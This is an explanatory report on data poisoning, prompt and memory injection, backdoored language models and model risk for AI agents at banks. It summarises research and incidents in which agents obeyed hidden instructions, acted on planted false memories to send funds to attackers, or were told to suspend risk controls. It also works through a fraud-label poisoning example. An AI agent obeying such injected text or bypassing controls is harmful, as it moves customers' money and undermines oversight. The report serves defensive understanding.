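# Data poisoning, model risk and feedback loops in agentic AI at financial institutions

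## How a bank's AI agent works and where it can fail

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, choosing which requests to send to other programs and acting on what they return. Banks use agents to search documents, write software, screen transactions for fraud and prepare loan decisions, and a few banks let agents finish some of this work without a person's approval. An agentic banking system is one or more agents with access to a bank's data and systems, along with their tools, memory and permissions.

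Such a system can do damage in three ways. In data poisoning, someone changes the system's later behaviour by deliberately corrupting data that it learns from, retrieves or remembers. Model risk, which does not require an attacker, is the possibility of loss because a model is wrong or the bank uses it for an unsuitable purpose. In a feedback loop, the system's output becomes part of its later input, so an error can repeat or grow with each pass. Where each of these problems can start depends on the agent's parts.

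### What an agent adds to a language model

By itself a language model takes in text and returns text. Ordinary software turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. That software gives the model a goal, some standing instructions from the bank and a list of tools. The model then returns either a finished answer or a tool call, which is a request to another program, for example to read an account or send a payment. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the text in front of the model, and runs the model again. If *c*ₜ stands for that text at step *t*, *a*ₜ for the model's output and *o*ₜ for what the tool sends back, then

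*c*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ + *a*ₜ + *o*ₜ

where the plus sign means that the pieces join end to end. (On long tasks the software usually has to shorten or summarise the older text.) The loop stops when the model gives a finished answer, or when a bound cuts it off: a limit on turns, time, money or retries that the model cannot override.

An agent's behaviour can change from one task to the next even if nobody has retrained the model, because every piece of *c*ₜ can influence the next call. The bank's instructions and outside data, such as a stranger's PDF, reach the model through the same channel, as text. The model may therefore treat a sentence in the PDF as an instruction, a failure that security researchers call prompt injection. EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), a paper by security specialists at European banks and insurers, gives the example of an invoice containing a hidden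 instruction for a bank's agent to delete audit logs, an action that a chatbot limited to writing text could not take.

The model plans inside the loop, splitting the goal into smaller tasks, picking a tool for each, looking at the result and revising its approach. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) defines agentic AI in roughly this way. Retrieval fetches documents from a store and places them in the model's input. An agent can therefore apply this month's lending policy without having learned it in training, but anyone who can edit the store can change what the agent does.

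The text of a task normally disappears when the task ends, but an agent with memory can save records and read them in later tasks. In a handoff, one agent passes its output to another as input. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market study from the non-profit research centre FinRegLab, describes systems in which a master agent brings in and dismisses other agents as needed, sometimes hundreds or thousands of them. The study also warns that firms use the word "agent" loosely, including for advice chatbots that cannot take any action.

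### The contrast with a credit score

Banks have long experience with a simpler arrangement, the single-model deployment: one model turns a fixed set of inputs into one output, which a person or a fixed rule then uses. A credit score is the standard case. In its plainest form, logistic regression, the model computes a probability of default

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ))

where the *x*'s are facts about the borrower, such as turnover or missed payments, and the *b*'s are weights that the bank has fitted to past loans with known outcomes. A rule outside the model does the rest, for instance by declining every applicant whose *p* exceeds 5%.

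Quick and colleagues point out that models of this sort are generally static. Developers refresh them from time to time on recent data, and between refreshes the same inputs give the same output. A bank can test one on old loans that it kept out of the fitting, compare predicted with actual defaults, and know fairly well how accurate the model is. An agent is not a fixed object that a bank can test this way. The number and order of its inputs vary from case to case, a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and the agent's output may be an action. Quick and colleagues add that checking each component in isolation may not show how the components will behave together.

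The two arrangements overlap, since most lending agents would contain a credit score as one of their tools. The score can be tested as well as before, but the agent now fills in its inputs, the *x*'s.

### One loan application, step by step

A hypothetical lending agent at a British bank handles 1,000 small-business applications a day. It is allowed to approve loans of up to £50,000 and sends larger or doubtful cases to a human underwriter. A bakery applies for £30,000 to buy an oven.

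| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The bakery applies | A form and twelve months of bank statements, uploaded by the applicant | Nothing |
| 2. The agent retrieves the lending policy | Passages on loans to food businesses, from the bank's document store | A search query |
| 3. The agent reads its memory | Notes on earlier applications, most of them its own | A search query |
| 4. The agent calls the credit model | A probability of default: 3% | Turnover, debts and years of trading, as the agent read them in the statements |
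| 5. The agent calls the fraud model | A fraud score: low | Identity and account details |
| 6. The agent decides | Nothing | An approval for £30,000 and a letter to the bakery |
| 7. The agent writes to memory | Nothing | A short note on the case and its outcome |
| 8. The agent hands the file on | Nothing | The file, to a second agent that draws up the contract and requests the payment |

Data enters at five points, but it visibly comes from a stranger only at the first. The notes at step 3 look internal, but the agent wrote them after reading other applicants' uploads, so a stranger's text can reach the bakery's case through the agent's memory days after it was sent. Some data also arrived before the bakery applied, through the language model's training and any updates its supplier has made since. EFR list such upstream changes among the things that can alter an agent's behaviour without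 anyone at the bank intending it.

On the other side of the table, the queries at steps 2 to 5 pass information between the bank's internal systems without changing anything. Steps 6 to 8 do make changes, including the approval, which commits the bank, and the handoff, which moves money. The note at step 7 seems the most harmless of the three, but it is the only one used as an input again, at step 3 of a later application.

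In step 4, the credit model depends on the agent's reading of the documents. Suppose the bakery's turnover is £480,000, but the agent reads it as £840,000 from a badly scanned page. The credit model then returns an estimate that is correct for a bakery with the higher turnover, but not for this one. Testing the credit model would not reveal the error, and testing the agent's reading on clean documents might not either. If such misreadings affect one application in a hundred, there would be ten a day. If the agent approved all ten at its limit, the bank would lend £500,000 a day on false figures.

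The real underwriting systems that Quick and colleagues heard about help applicants with forms, organise their data, trigger the predictive models and communicate the outcome. They differ a good deal in whether a member of staff makes the final decision.

### What banks let agents do in 2026

Surveys from 2026 find that many financial firms use agents, but very few give them as much authority as the invented agent has. The most informative survey on this point is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), for which the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, collected answers from 196 firms. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 80% of respondents had deployed agents, mostly to recommend actions that people then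 decided on and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or start payments, even including planned deployments. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), these detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

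A June 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, seems to contradict this. According to CIO Dive's account of the report, 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. Most of the gap probably comes from what counts as autonomy. An agent that files a support ticket unprompted has some autonomy, but few people would call that autonomy broad.

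Outside Britain the shares are lower. Of the 140 traditional institutions that answered the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's question on agents, 23% had deployed them, 24% were running pilots and 53% were doing neither. These figures are a rough guide and already somewhat old, because participants volunteered, assessed themselves between October 2025 and January 2026, and included a relatively high share of smaller institutions. In Hong Kong, the securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查：30%機構已採用 95%料加快應用*, 30% of respondents used agents in their operations and another 25% were piloting them, chiefly for finding information, drafting, software development and operational workflows, with some use around trading. Higher figures often count more than agents. ECB Banking Supervision's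 February 2026 figure, that more than 85% of the large banks it supervises use AI, covers AI in any form.

Reports on individual banks mix systems in daily use with plans. The Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 that the major US banks all run agents in areas such as wealth management and payments, and that several were tightening controls over them. An agent in a payments department does not necessarily have the power to send a payment. Deutsche Bank has used AI in its corporate lending since the summer of 2026, and its technology chief told Reuters that some decisions for smaller companies now take minutes instead of weeks. Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes* does not specify how much of that work an agent does or who gives the final approval. TD Bank in Canada is closer to the invented case. It has launched an agentic system for the preliminary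 assessment of mortgages, with human underwriters still involved, and says that summary work fell from 15 hours to under three minutes. That figure comes from a newsletter, AI Pulse Daily Brief, and should be treated with some caution.

When NatWest, Lloyds and Starling spoke to Reuters in December 2025, they were still preparing trials with the FCA of agents that act for retail customers. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that back-office use had been the norm until then. Deutsche Bank's plan for its agents to deal directly with its clients' agents is also still in preparation. The lending agent with its £50,000 limit is therefore ahead of common practice, because although reading, retrieving and summarising are now ordinary, the power to approve is rare.

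### Telling the failures apart

We can sort most failures of such an agent by asking whether there is an attacker and whether an error in the output returns as input and causes the next error. The second question is about errors in particular because every agent feeds its output back to itself through the loop *c*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ + *a*ₜ + *o*ₜ.

| | The error does not return | The error returns as input |
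|---|---|---|
| **An attacker** | Someone alters the lending policy in the document store, and the agent applies the false version: data poisoning | Someone gets a false note into memory, and later decisions repeat it: data poisoning and a feedback loop |
| **No attacker** | The agent misreads the bakery's turnover: model risk | The agent records the misreading in memory and relies on it when the bakery applies again: model risk and a feedback loop |

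Some attacks are not data poisoning. An applicant who forges a bank statement commits ordinary loan fraud. The forgery deceives the agent once, as it might deceive a clerk, and does not affect the next applicant's case. Hidden instructions in an uploaded statement are prompt injection, and they become a means of poisoning only if their effect persists, for example because the agent copies them into memory. Feedback loops can also form when no single answer is wrong. For example, many trading agents may each respond sensibly to a falling price by selling, and together push it down further.

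The right-hand column of the table shows where the classes overlap, and EFR treats that overlap as a single risk. According to EFR, an agent stores its earlier decisions and uses them as authoritative input for new ones, so an attacker who corrupts the store can redirect the new decisions. Over time the agent may settle into a closed loop that amplifies the fault, possibly even where human oversight formally exists. EFR's cases are workshop illustrations, not records of incidents, but the mechanism is easy to follow in the lending agent.

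Suppose someone plants a false entry in the agent's memory recording that the bank has already verified the income of every applicant who comes through a certain broker. The broker supplies 2% of applications, or 20 a day. For each one, the agent reads the entry, skips its own income check, approves the application, and writes a note that the applicant came through the broker and that income was in order. After five working days, the memory holds the planted entry and 100 notes consistent with it, all written by the agent in the normal course of business. If an investigator finds and deletes only the planted entry, the agent can keep approving applications based on the 100 notes.

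This incident began as data poisoning and spread through a feedback loop. It is also a case of model risk, because the bank let the agent use its notes as proof of income, though they were never suitable for that. An honest mistake in the first note would have done the same damage.

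## Data poisoning: corrupting what an agent learns, retrieves or remembers

The planted note about the broker corrupted the lending agent's memory. An attacker could also corrupt the text on which a supplier trained the language model, the examples and labels that the supplier or the bank later used to adjust a model, or the documents that the agent looks up while it works. All four are forms of data poisoning, but they differ a good deal in what access the attacker needs, how long the corruption lasts and what clean-up involves.

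| Data | Who could write to it | How long the corruption lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data of the language model | Anyone whose text ends up in the supplier's collection, much of which comes from the public web | As long as the bank uses that model, though further training may weaken it | Training a new model without the poisoned text, or possibly a lot of further clean training. A bank that buys its model can usually only switch to another |
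| Fine-tuning data and labels | Contractors, data vendors, bank staff, and customers whose complaints and confirmations become labels | Until a retraining on corrected data | Correcting or deleting the bad examples, then retraining |
| Retrieved documents | Staff with editing rights, for the bank's own store. For news and the web, anyone who can publish there | Until someone corrects or withdraws the document | Correcting the document and every stored copy |
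| Memory | Anyone whose messages or files the agent reads and takes notes on, and anyone who can get into the database | Until someone deletes the entry and the later entries that rest on it | Tracing and deleting all of those entries |

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that a supplier or bank carries out on selected examples after the main training. Labels are the right answers attached to examples, such as "fraud" or "legitimate" on a past payment.

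Deletion works for retrieved documents and memory because the corruption sits in a record that someone can find. But training spreads each training document's influence across billions of model parameters, and nobody can cleanly remove that influence afterwards.

Retrieval and memory work in much the same way. As Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of agents that search for information, an agent can store past experiences in long-term memory as embeddings (lists of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together) and look up the relevant ones as it would look up documents. The practical difference is that the agent writes these memories itself, whereas staff write the documents.

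### Poisoning, prompt injection and ordinary bad data

EFR classifies its example of an invoice with a hidden instruction to delete audit logs as prompt injection, and lists memory poisoning separately, under feedback loops. A single invoice can involve both, for example when an agent pays suppliers' invoices for a bank's business customers and keeps notes on each supplier in its memory.

| What the invoice contains | What the agent does | What to call it |
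|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction to send this payment to another account | Obeys once and saves nothing | Prompt injection |
| A hidden instruction to record a new account number for the supplier | Saves the number and uses it for later invoices | Prompt injection that leads to memory poisoning |
| A visible but false statement that the supplier has changed banks | Believes it and pays this invoice | Invoice fraud, and memory poisoning as well if the agent saves the number |
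| Correct details on a bad scan | Misreads the account number and saves it | Bad data, with no attacker |

When a prompt injection makes the agent save the attacker's account number, it poisons the agent's memory. A month later, the supplier sends a genuine invoice. It contains no hidden text for a filter on incoming documents to detect, but the agent pays the attacker because its own notes give that account. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) call this indirect memory injection in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, also distinguishes memory injection from prompt injection in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), because a corrupted memory continues to affect what the agent does.

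As with the forged bank statement and the misread turnover, the test is whether someone corrupted the data on purpose and whether the corruption affects later tasks. The bank can also use the answers to work out how much it has to clean up. A simple prompt injection affects one payment, while memory poisoning affects every payment that relied on the saved number.

Some writers use "poisoning" for any manipulated input. AFM's section on poisoned data, for example, includes false signals in a model's live inputs as well as corrupted training sets. Security researchers usually call a small change to a live input an adversarial perturbation. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) tests such an attack. The attacker uses known market data to work out a pattern too small to notice, then adds it to the stream of price data that reaches a trading program. The pattern fooled three prediction models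 on real stock data, including in tests where the attacker did not know the model. The attack did not change the models, so they would predict as before once the pattern stopped.

### The number of documents needed to corrupt a language model

Researchers used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed share of a model's training text, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, because 0.1% of an enormous collection is still a lot of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. The work was mainly a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

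The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of one), so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text at random. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

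The poisoned documents planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. In this case the model was supposed to write normally until it met the trigger and produce gibberish afterwards. To measure the effect, the researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. For a text of *N* tokens *w*₁ … *w*_N,

perplexity = e^(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁))

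where *p* is the probability that a language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Ordinary prose is fairly easy to predict and has a low perplexity. Random tokens have a very high one. Souly and colleagues judged that a rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the normal amount of training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the amount for the largest model. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's training text would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

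Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned Llama models still refused harmful requests. They also did about as well on standard tests as a model without the backdoor, so a bank's usual tests would probably not reveal it.

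Making a harmful payment when triggered is a much more complex behaviour for a bank's agent to learn than producing gibberish. The model would have to pick a particular tool, fill in valid details and do so only in the right circumstances. Souly and colleagues did not test backdoors of this kind, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. The fine-tuning experiment came closer to real harm, but the model still only produced text.

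A backdoor planted during the main training would also have to survive the supplier's later training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors do, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text only. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

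The commercial models that banks use may be much larger than 13 billion parameters, which adds further uncertainty. The flat trend across a twentyfold range of model sizes is good evidence, but applying it to larger models is still extrapolation. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to publish them where a supplier collects text and get them past its filters. This may be easier than it sounds, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. However, the attacker has to plant the documents before training, and the supplier can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

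Articles for financial readers sometimes omit these limits. PYMNTS's *Anthropic*, an article on a payments news site, presents the study alongside a remark by compliance managers that a few hundred bad documents could move billions in assets, although none of the models in the study could move assets. For a bank, the finding is mainly a reason to ask its supplier how it screens training data and tests for backdoors, since the bank cannot see the training data or the training process.

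Delivering the trigger, at least, would be fairly easy, because the lending agent reads whatever applicants upload. Anyone who knew the trigger could put it in a bank statement.

### Labels in a fraud model

Banks do control the training of many of their smaller models, including those that detect fraud. AFM lists altered labels among the attacks that can happen during training, but cites no case. Some labels come from customers, so an attacker can alter labels without breaking into the bank.

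A hypothetical bank uses a fraud model to estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent. When the estimate exceeds 10%, the bank holds the payment and asks the customer to confirm it. If the customer confirms and nobody complains within three months, the bank labels the payment legitimate. Every quarter, the bank retrains the model on the latest labels.

Last quarter's payments included 1,000 of one type, say first payments of £2,000 to £3,000 to newly opened business accounts. Of these, 200 were fraudulent, so the model estimates a fraud risk of about 20% for the type and the bank holds all such payments. A criminal group that controls both the paying and receiving accounts then makes 1,500 of these payments to itself. It confirms each one, and nobody complains. The next training set contains 2,500 payments of this type, 200 of them fraudulent. The estimate drops to 8%, the bank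 stops holding the payments, and the group can begin to send stolen money the same way.

In general, let *F* be the number of known frauds of a certain type, *L* the number of honest payments and *τ* the threshold at which the bank intervenes. The group needs *m* staged payments such that

*F* / (*F* + *L* + *m*) < *τ*, or *m* > *F*/*τ* − *F* − *L*

With the figures above, *m* has to be more than 1,000. The bank's total number of payments does not appear in the formula, because payments of other types carry little information about this one. The bank could process ten million of them a month without diluting the attack. Souly and colleagues also found that the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage, although a language model learns differently and the resemblance may be partly a coincidence.

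A real fraud model would be harder to fool than this. It uses many features at once, and the staged payments would probably have things in common that honest ones do not, such as shared devices, accounts of similar age, or money that travels in a circle. The attack also wears off after victims start to complain, because their payments are labelled "fraud" and a later retraining raises the estimate again. With quarterly retraining and a three-month wait for complaints, the group could still have about half a year before this happens.

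Evading a fraud model is a different and much more common crime than poisoning one. A thief who keeps each payment small to stay under a limit leaves the model just as good at catching everyone else. Poisoned labels change how the model scores every payment of the mislabelled type, including payments by criminals uninvolved in the attack.

When the lending agent assessed the bakery's application, it called the fraud model and received the answer "low". If that model had been trained on staged payments, the agent would still rely on the score, because nothing in the applicant's documents would reveal the problem.

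Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker might also poison a language model's fine-tuning data by infiltrating the outside contractors who often supply it. They add that few researchers have studied how feasible this is.

### False documents and false news

An attacker needs an employee's editing rights to corrupt the lending policy in a bank's own document store, and the bank can log every edit. The bank does not have this control over outside sources. Experiments on poisoned retrieval in finance have therefore concentrated on trading agents, which read news and social media that anyone may be able to influence.

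Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these experiments in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*. They built a trading system using a common design that divides the work among several agents. Analysts read prices, news and social media, researchers argue for and against buying, a trader proposes a trade, and a risk manager makes the final decision to buy, sell or hold. The system made one decision a day for Bitcoin and four large technology-related stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. The model's training data ended before this period, so it could not have included prices from those days.

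For each day Na and colleagues ran the system once on clean data and once under attack. They then calculated

success rate = (days on which the attack changed the decision to the one the attacker wanted) / (days on which the clean decision was something else)

so that the attacker gets no credit for decisions the system would have made anyway. They tried two kinds of attacker. An outsider could plant content in the web sources that the system reads but had no access to the system itself. An attacker with inside access could tamper with the prompt of one of the agents. Four of their five attacks gave these results with GPT-4.1:

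| Attack | Attacker's access | Success when aiming for "sell" | Success when aiming for "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated articles in place of 10% of the news | Web sources only | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Instructions added to 10% of social-media posts | Web sources only | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| One researcher told to argue the attacker's side | An agent's prompt | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Risk manager told to suspend its controls | An agent's prompt | 95.5% | 98.9% |

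Only the fabricated articles are data poisoning in the sense used here. The social-media attack is prompt injection, and the other two attacks require someone inside the system. An outsider using fabricated articles changed about one decision in five. When Na and colleagues raised the poisoned share of articles from 10% to 80%, the success rate for forcing a purchase rose only from 19.1% to 30.6%.

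Changing a single decision had almost no financial effect. An attempt with poisoned news raised the final value of a $100,000 portfolio by an average of $4. In the typical successful case, the portfolio's value did not change, because an order to sell has no effect when there is nothing to sell. A sustained attack did more damage. One version of the system, which decides by a majority vote of three analysts, beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.27 percentage points on clean data, but by only 0.27 points when the news was poisoned throughout the period.

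The voting system also best shows how much the arrangement of agents matters. When the attacker poisoned the news to force a sale, the attack succeeded on only 0.7% of days, because the other two analysts nearly always outvoted the deceived one. Attacks aimed at a purchase succeeded on 44.2% of days, because on many days one of the honest analysts already favoured buying and a single false vote completed the majority. With two of the three analysts deceived, the success rate rose to 68.7%. Splitting the work among agents still helped overall. Attacks aimed at a purchase succeeded 70.2% of the time against a single GPT-4.1 agent, compared with 29.1% to 48.1% for the various team designs.

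Na and colleagues replaced the articles themselves and did not measure how hard it would be for an outsider to get one false article in ten into a commercial news feed. All five assets get a lot of news coverage. It could be easier to mislead an agent about a small company with two stories a week, but they did not test one. Their backtest leaves out trading costs. Repeated runs varied by four or five percentage points, so small differences between attacks mean little.

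Other experiments give the attacker similarly limited access. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) examines what an attacker can do to a team of trading agents using only evidence that the team would accept in the normal way. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, study a simpler system in which a language model judges whether a headline is good or bad news and a trading program acts on that judgement. Their attacker writes headlines with content that the model reads but people cannot see, so staff who checked a headline on a screen would see nothing wrong. According to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, such headlines reduced the trading system's profit.

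A filter can search for hidden content, but invented news can mislead an agent without containing any. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) reports on invented news written to look ordinary, such as an article claiming that police had arrested a chief executive overnight. Over 10,000 decisions on 15 stocks in a trading simulator, the fabricated news succeeded 62% of the time on average, while attacks aimed at the agent's controls succeeded 14% of the time. The invented stories worked because they had the same marks of credibility as real news, so no filter that looks only at the text can separate the two. A defence has to check where the story came from and limit how much the agent may trade on it.

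Differences in design probably explain much of the gap between the 62% in *Fake News, Real Crashes* and the roughly 20% in the experiment by Na and colleagues. The agent in *Fake News, Real Crashes* had a policy of trusting its news feed, while Na and colleagues mixed each false article with nine real ones and passed the result through several other agents. If the designs do explain the gap, a bank's exposure depends heavily on how many independent sources its agent has to consult before acting.

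Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found none that both recorded the provenance of a piece of news and checked it against other sources. They also gave three recent language models a position in a stock and a single fake headline, and all three sold everything. In a simulated market full of such agents, one headline was enough to cause a crash. The models also sold everything when given the false press release that cost the American company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. The traders fooled by that hoax had no language models. The experiments therefore show that agents are easily fooled by false news, but not that they are more easily fooled than people under time pressure.

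Few banks are exposed in exactly this way for now. The AFM finds that fully autonomous trading by agents is not widespread and that people usually design the approvals around it. Poisoned web content could also reach an agent less directly. The AFM cites an analysis of 680 million citations in AI systems' answers, which found that these systems often rely on sites with user-written content, such as Reddit and Quora. If a bank's agent asks one of these systems to summarize a company's prospects, the summary may include claims from a planted forum post.

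### False memories

A false memory is more likely to influence an agent than a false article is, because the agent's instructions normally present memory as a record of what it has already done or learned, while a false article competes with every other article the agent retrieves. Patlan and colleagues set out to measure this difference in agents that handle cryptocurrency.

They divide the text in front of the model into four parts:

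*c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ)

where *p*ₜ is what the user asks, *d*ₜ is data from outside, *k* is fixed knowledge and *h*ₜ is the stored history. Prompt injection alters *p*ₜ or *d*ₜ. Memory injection alters *h*ₜ, and so comes back whenever the agent looks up the corrupted entry.

Patlan and colleagues began with a live test of ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building such agents. Bots built on it together managed more than $25 million at the time. The researchers connected an agent to an X account and to their own cryptocurrency wallet, then asked it for money in a reply to one of its posts. The agent sent 0.001 ether, a small but real transfer. They stopped this attack by marking outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

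The same warning did not protect the agent's memory. ElizaOS kept all users' conversations, from every platform, in one shared history. On the chat service Discord, the researchers sent the agent a message that contained a made-up record of earlier exchanges and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. Later, when a user on X asked for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. The attacker needed only the access that any member of the chat has. In another test, Patlan and colleagues assumed an attacker who could write directly to the agent's database, and a single false entry redirected a legitimate transfer. Both transfers took place on test networks, where the currency has no value.

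The researchers measured success rates on a benchmark of 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking a price and then placing an order, and 564 attacks. They placed the same malicious text either in data that a tool returned (prompt injection) or in the agent's memory (memory injection). They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Stronger models resisted prompt injection better, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted nearly all of it, but memory injection still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model. Telling the agent to ask for confirmation before any payment greatly reduced the success of prompt injection, but did much less against the subtler false memories, such as a record that the user had already approved the action.

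Fine-tuning worked better than warnings. Patlan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples that included false memories. This reduced the success rate of 121 memory attacks from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model still completed 87.1% of its ordinary tasks. However, these were simple tasks with one step each, and the training had prepared the model for this general type of attack. It is unknown how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapted to it. Restricting what an agent may write to its memory would address the problem earlier.

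The 55.1% is easy to misread. In the benchmark the false memory was already in place, and the agent always received it. A complete attack has to get through three stages:

*P*(success) = *P*(the agent saves the false entry) × *P*(it later retrieves the entry) × *P*(it acts on the entry)

The benchmark measures only the last of these. If an agent saved one in five false entries, retrieved half of those at the right moment and acted on 55.1% of the ones it retrieved, the attack would succeed about 5.5% of the time. That is low for one attempt, but an attacker who can easily submit applications or invoices may try many times.

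Suppliers have also replaced the models several times since. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which prompt injection through outside data still succeeded against models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations. Those tests suggest that the underlying weakness remains, but they do not give a current figure for false memories.

A bank could avoid the worst of the ElizaOS design by keeping each customer's history separate, so that a false memory could harm only the customer whose file it was in. The lending agent, though, relies on notes about earlier applicants, so its memory has to be shared. Banks can sometimes recall a payment, unlike cryptocurrency agents, whose blockchain transfers are final.

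### Real cases

No poisoning of a bank's production system appears to have been publicly confirmed. The closest thing to a claim of one is in *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*, a June 2026 article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. According to the article, several Western financial institutions detected unusual algorithmic trading in March 2025, which suggested that poisoning attacks had subtly altered data inputs and market signals.

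The article names none of the institutions, gives no source for the episode and describes the details as confidential. Even by its account, the events only suggested poisoning. Unusual trading has many other causes, such as a faulty data feed or a model operating in market conditions it was not designed for. The article then warns that a single imperceptible perturbation can fool trading models whether or not the attacker knows how they work. This closely matches the findings of *Taking Over the Stock Market*, the 2020 experiment with altered price data. That was a laboratory result about live inputs, not evidence that anyone attacked a bank in 2025. The episode should count as an unverified report until an institution or a supervisor confirms it.

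Na and colleagues describe real cryptocurrency losses involving AI agents, but none that clearly involve poisoning. In March 2025, someone allegedly used the dashboard of a trading agent called AIXBT to send it fraudulent prompts, and the agent transferred 55.5 ether to the attacker. As reported, the attacker commanded the agent directly, and there was no sign of lasting data corruption. In 2026, an OpenAI employee's agent sent $442,000 to a stranger who had asked for money. Na and colleagues classify that loss as the result of an unguarded action.

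AFM cites a false post on X in April 2025 as a market example. The post claimed that President Trump was considering a pause in tariffs, and within minutes the S&P 500 share index swung from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, then fell back. AFM attributes the swing partly to trading models that took in the rumour. People read it too, and AFM offers no evidence that whoever wrote the post was trying to deceive a model.

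The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. Financial firms often report trading incidents to their supervisors in confidence, and public databases of AI incidents have missed some incidents that regulators or newspapers disclosed. A bank may also record a poisoning attack as an ordinary model error. The AFM warns that corrupted inputs make it harder to reconstruct why a model produced a particular output.

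## Model risk when outputs become actions

Banks have an established routine for handling models that are wrong for reasons other than an attack. US supervisors set it out in April 2011 in guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. They replaced that guidance in April 2026, and the new text does not cover AI agents.

### The American guidance and its replacement

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates (OCC, 2011). One part of a model takes in data and assumptions, another processes them into estimates, and a third reports the estimates as information the business can use.

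The same guidance defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) explain in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that this covers both errors in the model and inappropriate use of it. A credit score may be wrong because its developers made a mistake fitting it. A score that works well for cafés may also cause losses when the bank applies it to property developers.

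Banks had three main defences. Developers had to build the model with a clear purpose, suitable data and proper tests. People independent of the developers then validated it by checking its design and comparing its estimates with actual outcomes. After that, the bank kept monitoring the model because customers and markets change. Nagaraj and Lee stress that validators need the competence to find flaws, an incentive to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed.

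On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew several related documents, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the defences but narrows the definitions. A model now has to be "complex", and simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them do not count. Model risk now means adverse *financial* consequences. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

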